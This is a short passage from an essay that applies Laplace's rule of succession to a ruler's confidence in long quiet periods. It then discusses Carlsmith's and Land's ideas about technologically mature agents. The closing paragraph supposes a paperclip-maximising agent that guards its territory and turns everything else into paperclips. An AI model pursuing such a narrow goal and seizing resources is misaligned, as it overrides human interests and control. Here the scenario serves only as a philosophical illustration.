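The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. If n years have passed without a surprise, and the ruler knows nothing else about how often surprises happen, the chance of none in the next m years is

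(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 quiet years, the chance of another 10,000 is only about 50%. To be 99% confident of a quiet million years, the ruler would need to have seen 99 million already. A good theory of physics could justify more confidence, but the ruler would be relying on the theory being complete.

Carlsmith doubts whether a civilisation at technological maturity could shape the world however it liked. Such a civilisation would still have to decide how its goal applied to new situations.

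However, maturity would make it much easier to tell a paperclip maker from an agent that valued intelligence for itself. With nothing useful left to learn, the paperclip maker could keep enough computers to guard its territory and turn the rest into paperclips, while Land's agent would go on building computers.
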